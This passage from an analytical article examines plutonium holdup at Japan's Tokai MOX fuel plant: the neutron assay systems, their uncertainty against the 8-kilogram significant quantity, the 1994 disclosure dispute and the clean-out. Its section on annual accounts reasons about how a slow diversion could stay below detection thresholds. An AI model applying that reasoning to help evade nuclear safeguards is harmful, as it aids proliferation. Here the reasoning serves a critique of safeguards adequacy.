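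- **Steel.** Errors in judging the thickness differ from box to box. The gamma-ray team also assumed throughout that the deposit lay at the centre of the equipment, and they noted that this could make their results too high across the plant. Steel has little effect on the neutron measurement.
- **Reference material and composition.** If the records misstate the amount of plutonium in the reference MOX, the mistake carries over to every box calibrated with it. The same applies if analysts use one average isotopic composition for the whole line and the average is wrong.

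In 2019, a team at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre used helium-3 slab counters to measure well-characterised MOX sources behind various shielding materials. *Neutron coincidence counters for disarmament verification* reports that the standard equations underestimated the masses by 15 percent on average. When the team used simulations to work out the detectors' efficiency, the results were typically a few percent too high, with some outliers. Averaging more readings would not have removed the 15 percent error, because it came from the model used to convert counts to mass in every measurement.

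### The 1996 system and later methods

By the mid-1990s, the deposits had grown so large that PNC needed a more accurate measurement. PNC and Los Alamos developed an improved version, Super GBAS, which went into the plant in June 1996. They aimed for an error of less than 10 percent and designed the system particularly to reduce the effects of uneven powder distribution within a glovebox and neutrons from neighbouring boxes. The system met the target in tests at the plant, and the IAEA and the Japanese inspectorate accepted it for inspections.

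Super GBAS's target makes the 1991 estimate of about 10 percent look optimistic for later conditions. If GBAS had still been achieving that figure comfortably, there would have been less reason to replace it with a system that had almost the same target. Neighbouring boxes would also have affected its measurements more as they filled up. Super GBAS arrived two years after the shortfall became public, so it could not have settled the dispute at the start.

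Ordinary neutron coincidence counting measures two rates, single neutrons and pairs, but a typical sample has at least three unknowns: the amount of plutonium, the extra fissions triggered inside it and the single neutrons produced by alpha particles. Multiplicity counting, which was spreading in the 1990s, adds the rate of triples, so analysts can solve for all three. Ensslin and colleagues recommend detectors that catch 40 to 60 percent of the neutrons, because the triple rate depends on the cube of the efficiency. At 10 percent efficiency, a detector catches all three neutrons in a given triple only once in a thousand times.

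Detectors can reach such efficiencies by surrounding a can or drum with tubes, which is hardly possible with a glovebox 3 metres tall. Even the PFPF container counters from 2000, with four and six slabs around a much smaller object, had an efficiency of only about 10 percent. Maruyama and colleagues mostly counted pairs of neutrons and used the known isotopic composition to calculate the contribution from alpha particles, which left two unknowns for two measurements. They had also planned long multiplicity measurements, but preparations for making Joyo fuel interfered.

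At the neighbouring conversion plant, staff concentrated instead on finding the powder. The large slabs there are 1 metre wide and 1.7 metres high, and Nakamura and colleagues explain that staff cannot use them to tell apart two deposits in a glovebox. In 2010 the plant introduced a small detector that staff carry to 57 fixed points around the room, counting for about two minutes at each. A full survey takes around five hours.

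To interpret the readings, the team divided the gloveboxes and pipes into 53 small volumes and simulated how strongly a source in each would register at each of the 57 points. If R is the table of simulated responses, A the list of neutron emissions from the volumes and M the list of measured counts, then:

M = R × A

Solving this directly for A proved unreliable. In a test with a source in a single volume, random errors of 15 percent in the readings distorted the calculated pattern. The team instead had a computer adjust the emissions until the predicted counts matched the measured ones as closely as possible. Staff can use the resulting map to decide where to clean, but it measures the amount of plutonium poorly. Nakamura and colleagues found it very difficult to convert the emissions to plutonium mass, partly because of americium build-up and neutrons produced by alpha particles.

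With the IAEA's authorisation, the conversion plant also began using this kind of simulation to correct its holdup measurements for neutrons that reach the detectors from other gloveboxes. According to Nakamura and colleagues, this eliminated the double counting and the bias it had caused. Super GBAS had tackled the same error at PFPF through the design of the detectors.

The physics behind these instruments has changed little. Geist, Santi and Swinhoe (2024) revised the field's standard 1991 manual as *Nondestructive Assay of Nuclear Materials for Safeguards and Security* and found most of the progress in instruments and analysis. Its chapter *Passive Neutron Instrumentation and Applications* (2024) covers neutron imagers, unattended monitoring and list-mode analysis, in which the electronics store each neutron's arrival time so that analysts can re-sort the pulses later.

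Some newer systems stay in place permanently. At the US Savannah River Site, workers use gloveboxes to unpack, dilute and repackage surplus plutonium. The existing method uses detectors on carts, which take occasional readings and lack a clear view of the interior. *Development of a Continuous, Unattended Quality Control Method* (2025) describes work by two US national laboratories on a permanent system that should be more accurate and interfere less with operations. Fixed detectors avoid the errors that come from repositioning equipment, and they can show a deposit growing between inventories. They still need a calibration that reflects where the powder is.

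Recovering the powder before a count, as the IAEA advises, is still more accurate than measuring it in place. Nakamura and colleagues put the uncertainty for recovered powder in a container at about a tenth of that for powder still in a glovebox. If a glovebox holds 10 kilograms and the in-place measurement has an error of 10 percent, the uncertainty is 1 kilogram. If staff recover 8 kilograms, measure them to 1 percent and measure the remaining 2 in place to 10 percent, the combined uncertainty falls to about 0.2 kilograms, provided the two errors are independent.

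## Why the measurement could not rule out a missing bomb's worth

In May 1994 the powder was still in the gloveboxes, so the claim that no plutonium was missing depended heavily on GBAS. The Nuclear Control Institute, a non-proliferation advocacy group in Washington, argued that GBAS could not support that claim. On 4 May its director wrote to the US Secretary of State that, with so much plutonium measured with so much uncertainty, it was "impossible" for the IAEA to conclude with the required confidence that nobody had diverted a significant quantity. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994) contains the passage because North Korea, then in a dispute with the agency, had quoted it in a protest.

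Lyman later put the shortfall at about 69 kilograms and the overall uncertainty at about 15 percent. Even if all 69 kilograms were in the equipment, he argued, the assay alone could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that someone had removed at least 8 kilograms.

The argument is that inspectors could not tell from a GBAS reading of 69 kilograms whether all 69 kilograms were in the equipment or some were missing. An accurate detector would give that reading if the equipment held 69 kilograms of powder, but so would a detector that read 13 percent too high if the equipment held 61 kilograms and the other 8 were gone.

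### Excluding a loss and detecting one

Let S be the shortfall in the books and H the holdup that GBAS measured. The estimated loss L is then:

L = S − H

For now, we assume that the books are exact, so all the error is in H, and that GBAS read exactly 69 kilograms, so L is zero. We also assume that the reported percentages are one standard deviation, σ. Then σ is 6.9 kilograms at 10 percent and 10.4 kilograms at 15 percent.

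One way to test Lyman's claim is to ask how large a loss the reading could exclude. If errors follow a normal distribution, 95 percent of them fall below 1.645 standard deviations, so the upper limit on the loss is:

L + 1.645σ

This gives 11.4 kilograms at 10 percent error and 17.0 at 15 percent. Both are above 8, so Lyman is right on these assumptions. If 8 kilograms had been missing, GBAS would have had a 12 percent chance of reading 69 kilograms or more with the smaller error, and 22 percent with the larger one.

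The assay was good evidence against the loss of half or more of the plutonium. It could not rule out the loss of one bomb's worth, or two if the error was 15 percent.

A stricter test asks how reliably the system would raise an alarm. An IAEA advisory group recommended in the 1970s that safeguards should detect a diversion with 90 to 95 percent probability while keeping false alarms to 5 percent. Lyman gives the formula that the agency once used for the smallest loss a plant's accounts could be expected to reveal:

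E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative measurement uncertainty and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories. The 3.29 is the sum of two margins of 1.645. The alarm threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero to keep false alarms to 5 percent. A real loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above that threshold to set off the alarm 95 percent of the time.

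With the GBAS error in place of δ × A, the smallest reliably detectable loss is 22.7 kilograms for a 10 percent error and 34 kilograms for a 15 percent error, or roughly three to four significant quantities. A loss of 8 kilograms would have triggered the alarm only 31 percent of the time with the smaller error and 19 percent with the larger.

Accepting more false alarms would not have made GBAS adequate, although Lyman argues that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the world should tolerate more of them in return for better detection. To catch an 8-kilogram loss 95 percent of the time, inspectors would have had to set the threshold so low that 69 percent of inventories with nothing missing would trigger a false alarm at 10 percent error, and 81 percent at 15 percent error. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators may start to ignore frequent false alarms or even switch the system off.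 The IAEA glossary gives 1 percent as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate. At that rate, the chance of detecting the loss falls to 12 percent with the smaller error and 6 percent with the larger.

### How accurate GBAS would have had to be

To exclude an 8-kilogram loss, the measurement's standard deviation must be no more than 8 ÷ 1.645, or 4.9 kilograms, which is about 7 percent of the 69-kilogram deposit. To detect the loss reliably, it must be no more than 8 ÷ 3.29, or 2.4 kilograms, which is about 3.5 percent. Super GBAS could have met its target of less than 10 percent and still been too imprecise for either purpose on a deposit of this size.

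Reducing the deposit would have worked as well as improving the detector. These are the largest amounts of holdup at which each test can succeed:

| Measurement error (one standard deviation) | Holdup at which GBAS could exclude an 8 kg loss | Holdup at which it could reliably detect one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 kg | 24 kg |
| 15% | 32 kg | 16 kg |

In 1990 the plant's holdup was about 20 kilograms. With a 10 percent error, GBAS passed both tests at that amount, and it would have come very close to passing them at the roughly 25 kilograms the designers expected. The same percentage error became a problem only as the deposit grew.

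### One standard deviation or two

All of this depends on whether the reported percentages are one standard deviation or two, which none of the sources specify. Nuclear Monitor gave an official "error margin" of 10 percent and added that some engineers thought it could be as high as 15. The Japanese newspaper Mainichi Shimbun gave a range of 5 to 10 percent. Engineers often quote a margin of two standard deviations, which covers about 95 percent of results. If they did so here, σ is half the reported percentage.

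| Reported error | Taken as | σ | Upper limit on the loss | Smallest reliably detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One standard deviation | 6.9 kg | 11.4 kg | 22.7 kg |
| 10% | Two standard deviations | 3.5 kg | 5.7 kg | 11.4 kg |
| 15% | One standard deviation | 10.4 kg | 17.0 kg | 34.0 kg |
| 15% | Two standard deviations | 5.2 kg | 8.5 kg | 17.0 kg |

Lyman's claim fails in only one of these four cases. If the error was 10 percent and that meant two standard deviations, GBAS could exclude an 8-kilogram loss. At 15 percent it narrowly could not, even if that also meant two standard deviations. GBAS could not reliably detect such a loss in any of the four cases. Only Mainichi's figure of 5 percent would make detection reliable, and only if it meant two standard deviations.

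Lyman probably had one standard deviation in mind. In the same paper he calculates that, with 150 kilograms of plutonium in scrap at Tokai and an average measurement precision of 10 percent, a diversion would have to exceed six significant quantities before inspectors could detect it with 95 percent confidence. Ten percent of 150 is 15 kilograms, and 3.29 times that is 49 kilograms, or 6.2 significant quantities. This matches Lyman's figure only if 10 percent is one standard deviation. But the engineers who supplied the GBAS estimate may have meant something else.

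### Errors that all the gloveboxes share

So far the percentage has applied to the total. If it applied to each glovebox separately, and the errors were independent, the total would be much more certain.

The three fullest gloveboxes averaged 14.3 kilograms each. If the other 14 held the remaining 26 kilograms of the shortfall, they averaged 1.9 each. With independent errors of 15 percent, the standard deviation of the total is:

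σ = 0.15 × √(3 × 14.3² + 14 × 1.9²) ≈ 3.9 kg

If every reading is wrong by the same percentage, nothing cancels and σ stays at 10.4 kilograms.

GBAS can rule out a missing bomb's worth if the uncertainty is 3.9 kilograms, which puts the upper limit on the loss at 6.4 kilograms, but not if the uncertainty is 10.4 kilograms. Whether Lyman's argument holds can therefore depend on how the errors are related, even when everyone agrees on the 15 percent figure.

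Real errors would have been a mixture of the two kinds, but the shared part quickly becomes the main source of error in the total. If half of the variance in each reading came from a common cause and half was independent, the standard deviation of the total would be 7.8 kilograms, much closer to the fully shared case than to the fully independent one.

A common cause is plausible, because Abedin-Zadeh and colleagues used a computer model to help calibrate GBAS, and a mistake in that model could have affected all 17 results.

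Published accounts of the 15 percent figure do not make clear how much of the uncertainty was shared. In 2005, Lyman wrote that "measurement biases" contributed to the overall uncertainty. In 2014, Kuperman and colleagues, including Lyman, attributed it to the system's "imprecision" in an otherwise similar passage. In the IAEA's vocabulary, bias is systematic error, while poor precision means large random error. But both passages call 15 percent the overall uncertainty, which suggests that it already applied to the total. If so, the 10.4-kilogram figure is right and no further averaging is needed.

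The direction of a shared error matters too. If a detector reads too low, plutonium seems to be missing when it is not, which embarrasses the operator but leads to an investigation. Reading too high is what can conceal a real loss. Neutrons from neighbouring gloveboxes always push the GBAS result upwards, so this error would have helped to hide a theft.

Because the powder was unevenly distributed, staff could also have reduced the uncertainty by emptying only the three fullest gloveboxes. If they had measured the recovered powder with a tenth of the error, the standard deviation would have fallen from 10.4 kilograms to about 4, even with a shared error of 15 percent on the 26 kilograms left in place. That would have been enough to exclude an 8-kilogram loss, but not to detect one reliably.

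### Comparison with the expected accuracy

The IAEA's reference uncertainty for a plutonium fuel plant is 0.5 percent, as one standard deviation. In its letter, the institute described 70 kilograms as a tenth of the plant's annual throughput, which implies that about 700 kilograms of plutonium passed through each year. Half a percent of that is 3.5 kilograms. The error in the GBAS total was two to three times as large, before adding errors from any other part of the account.

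Even an uncertainty of 3.5 kilograms would not have fully met the IAEA's detection goal. A plant with that uncertainty could rule out a loss of 8 kilograms, because the upper limit on its loss would be 5.8 kilograms, but the smallest loss it could reliably detect would be 11.5 kilograms. With an uncertainty of 0.5 percent, a plant can reliably detect an 8-kilogram loss only if it handles less than about 490 kilograms of plutonium a year.

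The agency had long known about this gap. Jim Lovett, a former IAEA official, described its history in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990). Besides the 8-kilogram goal, the agency had a second, looser standard for judging operators' accounts, based on what instruments could do in the late 1960s. In the mid-1980s it decided not to tighten this standard, reasoning that this would penalise operators who adopted good measurement methods. According to Lyman, the looser standard did not appear in the agency's revised criteria of 1991.

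One of Lovett's points about reprocessing plants applies equally to PFPF. If the uncertainty in an honest account is much larger than 8 kilograms, he argued, there is little reason to search it for falsifications of that size. Inspectors could have checked every entry in PFPF's books, found them all genuine and still not known whether 8 kilograms were missing.

The comparison with 0.5 percent needs some care, because that value applies to a single balance period and the 69 kilograms had built up over more than five years. If the operator had entered the GBAS result in each year's inventory, a constant calibration error would have affected both the opening and closing figures, and most of it would have cancelled. If the holdup grew from 56.5 to 69 kilograms during a year and every reading was 15 percent too low, the error in that year's MUF would be only 15 percent of the 12.5-kilogram increase,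 or 1.9 kilograms. The annual account could look acceptable even though the total remained uncertain by 10.4 kilograms.

A thief would therefore have done best to take the plutonium slowly. Taking 8 kilograms in one year would have produced a discrepancy of about two standard deviations in that year's account, assuming 3.5 kilograms of ordinary uncertainty plus the 1.9 from GBAS. Spreading the same theft over the period from October 1988 to May 1994 would have required taking only about 120 grams a month, or 1.4 kilograms a year. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that however small a loss the IAEA can detect within a given period, a state might still take the same amount by spreading it over a longer one.

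Lovett favoured closing the balance every few days and applying a statistical test for changes in the slope of the cumulative MUF. This would have helped detect a sudden theft. But PFPF's cumulative MUF was already climbing because of the holdup, and a steady theft that began with production would have made the line slightly steeper from the start, leaving no change in slope for the test to detect. A thief who always took about 12 percent of the growing shortfall would have left the same pattern as a detector with a fixed calibration error.

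### Seals, cameras and inspectors

The main reply to the institute's argument is that inspectors did not have to rely on measurement alone. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that judging safeguards only by the precision of the accounts underrates them, because seals, cameras and checks on a plant's design can block some ways of taking material and make others less likely. According to CNIC, the Japanese government made a similar point about its 2004 plutonium accounts. CNIC answered that material balances were still the core of the system.

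The IAEA calls these measures containment and surveillance. Containment uses walls, containers and other physical barriers, usually with seals that reveal whether anyone has opened them. Surveillance uses cameras, other recording devices or inspectors who watch in person. If inspectors have measured a can of powder and sealed it, they can rely on that measurement while the seal is intact. Radiation detectors at a doorway can register plutonium leaving.

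These are serious obstacles to a thief. At the composition of PFPF's calibration container, 8 kilograms of plutonium would be about 31 kilograms of MOX powder. A thief would have to get that powder out of a sealed glovebox and then out of the building without spreading contamination or triggering a detector. Removing it gradually could reduce each load to about half a kilogram of powder, but the thief would then have to evade the same controls dozens of times. This difficulty is a good reason, independent of GBAS, to think that the plutonium was in the gloveboxes.

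The strength of that reason is much harder to judge. Suppose the cameras, seals and inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a theft of 8 kilograms, independently of GBAS. With a 10 percent measurement error, GBAS would miss the theft 69 percent of the time. Both would miss it only about 7 percent of the time, so the combined detection probability would be about 93 percent, within the range that the advisory group recommended.

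But nearly all of that comes from the assumed 90 percent, and the Office of Technology Assessment found the contribution of such measures very difficult to quantify. Engineers can test a neutron detector against known amounts of plutonium, but no comparable trial shows how often a determined state would defeat its own plant's cameras. It is also doubtful that the cameras would fail independently of the measurement, because an operator willing to exploit the measurement error would probably have planned for the cameras too. The IAEA lists tampering with containment and surveillance among the ways to conceal a diversion.

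These measures also work better on items than on loose powder. An operator can seal a closed container but not a running blender. A camera or an inspector can confirm that one container entered a glovebox and another came out, but not how many grams stayed in the machinery. Kuperman and colleagues note a similar limit at reprocessing plants, where many areas are too full of pipes, valves and tanks to monitor this way. They consider seals and cameras a useful complement to accounting but no substitute for it.

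When a camera fails or a seal breaks, the IAEA ultimately measures what is there rather than assuming that somebody has taken material. At PFPF, inspectors would have had to rely again on GBAS, whose accuracy was in dispute. The agency can also seal unverified material until a better measurement is possible. Sealing the gloveboxes in 1994 would have protected the powder inside them from then on, but it could not have shown whether anyone had taken powder from the line in the previous five years.

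## The 1994 disclosure and the dispute over whether plutonium was missing

The IAEA was not satisfied with GBAS either. According to Lyman, the agency asked PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, take out the powder and have a laboratory analyse it, and PNC balked. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Japan and the agency had discussed the build-up for years. The discussions stayed private until the Nuclear Control Institute published a letter about the plant in May 1994.

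| Date in 1994 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | IAEA inspectors check the holdup during a routine monthly inspection, according to Japanese officials |
| 4 May | The institute writes to the US Secretary of State, Warren Christopher |
| 9 May | The institute makes the letter public |
| 10 May | Japanese officials acknowledge the 70 kg and deny that any of it is missing |
| 12 May | South Korean radio reports that Japan has answered a request from Seoul for an explanation |
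| 24 May | North Korea writes to the UN Secretary-General, alleging concealment |
| 25 May | The IAEA issues a press release defending its handling of the plant |
| 3 June | North Korea accuses the IAEA of a double standard |
| 20 June | The British government tells Parliament that it has full confidence in the IAEA's assessment |

Nuclear Monitor reported that the institute got its information from the IAEA. A North Korean document that the IAEA circulated in July quotes parts of the letter. In the quoted parts, the institute's director wrote that the agency had recently told Japan to clean out the plant and take a new inventory because the holdup exceeded the agency's limits for effective safeguards. This matches Lyman's account of the private dispute. Lyman is not a fully independent source, however, because he had worked for the institute before he wrote the account.

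The United States had some power over the plant. *International Responses to Japanese Plutonium Programs* (Skolnikoff, Suzuki and Oye, 1995) describes a 1988 agreement in which Washington gave Japan's plutonium programmes advance approval for 30 years. The agreement covered almost all the plutonium in spent fuel from Japan's light-water reactors, the usual commercial type. Either government could suspend it to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation, though Skolnikoff and colleagues thought a total suspension very unlikely.

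### What each side claimed

The Foreign Ministry's press secretary, Terusuke Terada, insisted on 10 May that the plutonium was not missing: "It is there." Yukiya Amano, who ran the ministry's nuclear energy division and later led the IAEA, said that Japan had told the agency everything and hidden nothing. But other officials conceded that they had not told the public, because they had not considered the matter suitable for an announcement. The timing was awkward, since in June Japan's Atomic Energy Commission published a long-term programme that promised more openness about plutonium.

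The institute called the material "presently unaccounted for" and argued that the error in the GBAS measurement was too large for the IAEA to rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The published passages of its letter do not accuse anyone of taking plutonium. Japan's claim that all the powder was in the gloveboxes could therefore be true even if, as the institute argued, nobody had shown it.

The institute wanted PNC to stop production until staff had cleaned out the equipment and established how much plutonium was inside. The Independent reported that the institute thought the plant should stay closed "until the integrity of safeguards is restored". A practical reason to stop was that further production would have added to the deposit and made the total less certain.

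The IAEA's press release of 25 May was titled "Japanese Nuclear Material Under Full Safeguards". Lord Kennet asked whether the agency had established the plutonium's origin and status beyond doubt, and what would happen next. In a written answer in Hansard (1994), Lord Strathclyde, a British minister, only summarised the release and expressed the government's confidence in it. According to his summary, the plutonium remained under full safeguards and was not, and had not been, missing or unaccounted for.

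The release combined two claims that need different evidence. Material is under safeguards if the operator must account for it and inspectors have the right to check. That was true of everything at PFPF, but it does not establish how much plutonium was in the gloveboxes. Skolnikoff and colleagues make the same unsupported inference when they write that all of Japan's plutonium is under safeguards "and thus all accounted for". If the IAEA had been satisfied that it knew the quantity, it would have had little reason to ask PNC to open the gloveboxes.

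Jinzaburo Takagi, a nuclear physicist who led CNIC, came closest to reconciling the two sides. Though a prominent critic of Japan's nuclear programme, he told The Christian Science Monitor that this was probably not diversion. He worried that other countries might suspect diversion if the IAEA could not establish exactly where the plutonium was. He also told reporters that such a large discrepancy cast doubt on Japan's nuclear controls, and asked why Japan could "get away with this" when North Korea faced attack over smaller amounts.

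### North Korea's charge

North Korea had an obvious interest in that comparison, because Japan, the United States and the IAEA suspected it of diverting plutonium to weapons and were pressing it to account for its material. The UN's *Letter dated 24 May 1994 from the Permanent Representative* (1994) transmitted North Korea's first formal complaint, which alleged that Japan had concealed plutonium at Tokai. On 3 June, a spokesman for North Korea's atomic energy department answered the IAEA's press release. He accused the agency of making an issue of a tiny amount of North Korean plutonium while "zealously defending" a far larger undeclared amount in Japan, and demanded inspections of every Japanese nuclear facility.

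Amano rejected any comparison with North Korea because, he said, Japan's facilities were under safeguards and North Korea's were not. That was too simple, because IAEA inspectors had visited North Korean facilities and taken samples there. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, their work in 1992 revealed that North Korea was hiding information about how much nuclear material it had produced. The more important difference is that the IAEA suspected some of North Korea's plutonium had never entered the accounts, whereas Tokai's operator had recorded the plutonium when it arrived, and the dispute was over how much of it was still in the plant.

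North Korea's description of the 70 kilograms as "undeclared" is therefore misleading. In safeguards, the term refers to material that a state has not reported to the IAEA. Even if PNC left the holdup out of its inventories, its delivery records would still have included the plutonium, and the IAEA could have seen the resulting shortfall.

But the complaint about unequal treatment had some merit. Eight kilograms of plutonium would be equally useful in a weapon whether or not it had once been recorded in a ledger. The institute, whose letter showed no sympathy for North Korea's position, also wrote that the IAEA could not be more lenient with one member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty than with another.

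North Korea attached press quotations to its statement. It selected them itself and apparently translated some back into English, so they do not reliably show what the newspapers printed. It quoted The Christian Science Monitor as reporting that the plutonium had built up in a reactor without the IAEA's knowledge. The original article reported that the plutonium was in gloveboxes and described the years of consultation with the agency. North Korea also included Takagi's remark about what other countries might think, but left out his name and his view that diversion was unlikely.

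Some of the other quotations conflict with better evidence. One, attributed to The Japan Times, credited the institute with tipping off the IAEA, but the information had gone from the IAEA to the institute. Another, from the Italian newspaper *Il manifesto*, put all 70 kilograms in three of the 17 gloveboxes, which would have left an unknown extra amount in the other 14. Japanese officials had put about 43 kilograms in those three and had counted the rest separately. After PNC took reporters around the plant, the Associated Press raised a fair question, also quoted in the selection, about why the public had heard nothing for almost six years.

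### What was new in May 1994

The Russian news agency Itar-Tass, citing PNC, reported that IAEA inspectors had found the plutonium in April. But Japanese officials said the April inspection was a routine visit in which inspectors had verified the quantity of residue.

The officials' version is much more likely. Engineers and inspectors had known of the deposit almost since start-up and had been measuring it with GBAS for nearly four years, so nobody could have discovered it in April 1994, although the inspectors may have obtained a new and higher figure for it then.

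PNC staff and the Los Alamos team had published papers on the holdup in 1990 and 1991, so specialists outside the plant had reason to know about it. The wider public learned of it only in 1994, when the deposit was far larger.

PNC had measured the deposit from outside, but the powder had not undergone the laboratory analysis that the IAEA wanted. Whether it should be called unmeasured therefore depends on the standard used.

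### How the operator booked the holdup

The accuracy of the term "unaccounted for" also depends on whether PNC used the GBAS results to count the powder in its physical inventory or left the powder out, which would make it appear as a shortfall.

Lyman calls the 69 kilograms MUF, which implies that PNC left the holdup out of its inventory. He also writes that the later clean-out reduced the plant's MUF, which recovering powder can do if the powder was not already in the inventory. Nuclear Monitor reported in June 1994 that officials had not included the discrepancy in their records of the plant's total plutonium until the institute asked about it. North Korea quoted CBS as reporting that Japan had failed to register the plutonium. The two news reports may share a source, so they may not be independent confirmation.

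Other evidence suggests that PNC did enter it. The operator used GBAS for its material accounts after May 1990. Japanese officials' description of the April inspection fits the monthly checks that Menlove and colleagues had outlined for holdup treated as verified inventory. The IAEA also insisted that the plutonium had never been unaccounted for.

In what looks like a compromise, Skolnikoff and colleagues write in a footnote that the 70 kilograms was "originally reported as MUF" and then turned out to be holdup, which was treated as fully accounted for. This could mean that PNC moved it from one category to the other in 1994, or only that the press and the institute had first described it as MUF. PNC partly funded their study, and the footnote relies on the IAEA's press release and on *Atoms in Japan*, a nuclear industry magazine.

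| How PNC may have booked the holdup | Cumulative MUF by May 1994 | Accounts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of every inventory | About 69 kg | Lyman; Nuclear Monitor |
| Entered each year from GBAS readings | Near zero, apart from measurement error | The IAEA's press release; the operator's use of GBAS |
| Left out at first, then entered in 1994 | About 69 kg before the change, near zero after it | One reading of Skolnikoff and colleagues |

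If PNC left the holdup out every year, the average annual shortfall would have been about 12.5 kilograms. That is about 3.6 times the standard deviation that the IAEA's reference value implies for PFPF, enough to raise an alarm in a typical year. Shortfalls that large would explain the long private consultations, but they would make the IAEA's claim that the plutonium had never been unaccounted for hard to defend. If PNC entered the GBAS results instead, the consultations would have been about whether inspectors could accept such an uncertain figure.

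Japan's published plutonium totals are too coarse to help settle the dispute. Skolnikoff and colleagues cite an official figure of 4.6 tonnes of separated plutonium in the country at the end of 1993. The government had rounded that figure to the nearest 100 kilograms, and the holdup was less than 100 kilograms, or about 1.5 percent of the total.

The sources may conflict because they refer to different records. PNC could have included the holdup in the accounts it kept for inspectors but left it out of a separate statement of the plant's total. In that case, the IAEA and Nuclear Monitor could both be right, and Lyman would be using MUF loosely for plutonium that nobody had measured well enough. This is the simplest explanation, but none of the sources quotes the plant's ledger, and the IAEA's release, as Hansard summarises it, does not specify how PNC recorded the powder.

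The answer affects how much evidence there was that all the plutonium was still in the plant. In a strict account that left out the holdup, the 69 kilograms would have been calculated from records of deliveries and shipments and from measurements of everything outside the deposits, without using GBAS. The amounts officials gave for the gloveboxes add up to about 72.5 kilograms, 5 percent more. Two separate estimates that close would be good evidence that the powder explained the shortfall, although they could not rule out the loss of a few kilograms.

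But if the 69 kilograms was itself a GBAS reading that Lyman called MUF, both figures would come from the same detector and comparing them would add no information. The useful number would then be the MUF that remained after PNC had recorded the holdup, which none of these accounts gives.

PFPF's material balance reports for 1989 to 1994 could settle the matter, because they would show either an entry for holdup in each ending inventory or a MUF that grew from several kilograms to tens of kilograms. They could not make the GBAS reading more accurate, since the 70-kilogram estimate is equally uncertain whether it is recorded as inventory or as MUF. PNC had to recover the powder to get a better figure, and in 1994 Japan agreed with the IAEA to cut the holdup to 15 kilograms.

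## Cleaning out the equipment and closing the account

If PNC met the 15-kilogram target, a 15 percent error in measuring the deposit through the glovebox walls would be only 2.25 kilograms. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would then be about 7.4 kilograms, just under one significant quantity, compared with 34 kilograms when the deposit was 69 kilograms. To reach the target, PNC had to recover about 55 kilograms of plutonium from machines that it had never fully emptied.

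### What the IAEA's request involved

Removing the powder, as the IAEA had asked, would not have been enough for an accurate laboratory analysis. *Toward long-term storage of nuclear materials in MOX fuels fabrication facility* (Hirooka, Nakamichi and colleagues, 2023) reports that residues recovered from Tokai's gloveboxes contain oil, fragments of grinding wheels and other debris. A small sample may not represent the rest, so staff have to blend or purify the material before they sample it.

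Neutron counting is also less reliable for dirty powder, because moisture and other light elements make the powder emit extra neutrons. Lyman puts the error at 10 to 50 percent for heavily contaminated scrap at Tokai, even with a counter that Los Alamos developed for scrap. If PNC had recovered 60 kilograms of plutonium and measured it with a 10 percent error, the uncertainty would have been 6 kilograms, hardly better than leaving the plutonium in place. A 1 percent error would have reduced the uncertainty to 0.6 kilograms.

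The agency asked for the same remedy for Tokai's old scrap. In 1998 it announced a five-year programme in which the operator would make the scrap more uniform so that laboratories could analyse it. Lyman found almost nothing public about how the programme turned out.

Published accounts of the dispute do not give PNC's reasons for resisting, but the practical ones are easy to see. Takahashi and colleagues had already reported that the machines were hard to overhaul and that cleaning disrupted production. A much later job at PFPF gives an idea of the work involved in cutting gloveboxes open. Crews dismantled three linked gloveboxes, with a combined volume of about 37 cubic metres, between September 2019 and March 2021 (Shinozaki, Aita and colleagues, 2022, *Decommissioning of Pre-dismantling Temporary Waste Storage Facility 3*).

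The crews separated the gloveboxes from the rest of the line and sprayed paint inside to fix loose powder to the surfaces. They built a sealed five-room tent around the boxes, with an exhaust system that drew air inwards. Workers in suits with a piped air supply then cut up the boxes and machinery and packed the pieces into waste containers. The job took 19 months, partly because neighbouring gloveboxes were only 2 to 2.5 metres apart.

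Other staff had spent years recovering powder from these boxes through the glove ports, but some of the powder remained behind the window panels, around the base plates and in small gaps in the machines. In one box they could not reach the floor and could only vacuum it. When the crews started cutting, the fine powder rose into the air. PNC would have faced similar problems in 1994, with far more plutonium in the boxes.

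Cost was another obstacle. An official quoted by Nuclear Monitor in 1994 said replacing one glovebox cost tens of millions of dollars. Even at $10 million each, replacing all 17 would have cost $170 million.

### The clean-out of 1994 to 1996

After the disclosure, PNC agreed to shut the plant down, recover the powder, and install better detectors and equipment that would trap less powder. The same official said in May 1994 that the plant had already begun replacing some of the gloveboxes, so publicity did not prompt all of this work. But the shutdown was a new concession, which the Nuclear Control Institute had demanded.

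In the IAEA's *MOX Fuel Cycle Technologies for Medium and Long Term Deployment* (2000), PNC's successor, the Japan Nuclear Cycle Development Institute, acknowledged that several of the original machines needed improvement. The machinery inside PFPF's gloveboxes had to be more complex than at the older Tokai plant so that it could run automatically. Operators also raised the batch size from 15 to 38 kilograms of MOX. Both changes probably made the holdup worse, since complicated machines have more corners where powder can settle and larger batches put more powder in motion at once. The new equipment included a press with its own powder recovery system and a unit that combined the grinding, measuring and inspection of pellets.

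Shinozaki and colleagues explain that the three gloveboxes dismantled by 2021 had housed a unit that mixed additives into MOX powder and formed it into granules. The unit entered service in January 1993 and was the first at the plant to move powder through pipes in a stream of air instead of in containers. Powder stuck to the pipes, and the unit had more holdup than other equipment.

This unit could explain two puzzling features of the 1994 figures. Officials said the accumulation had soared in the previous year, which was the unit's first full year of use, and three gloveboxes held about 43 of the roughly 70 kilograms. If all 43 kilograms had collected in this unit, it would have trapped about 2.7 kilograms a month, and the rest of the line would have gained only a few kilograms since 1990. The evidence is circumstantial because the 1994 reports did not name the three gloveboxes. PNC and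 its successors used the unit until January 2011, by which time it had processed about 20 tonnes of MOX.

According to Lyman, PNC announced in November 1996 that it had reduced the plant's MUF to less than 10 kilograms. It had spent $100 million to remove and clean old gloveboxes and install new ones. If the official's price per box was right, PNC cannot have replaced all 17.

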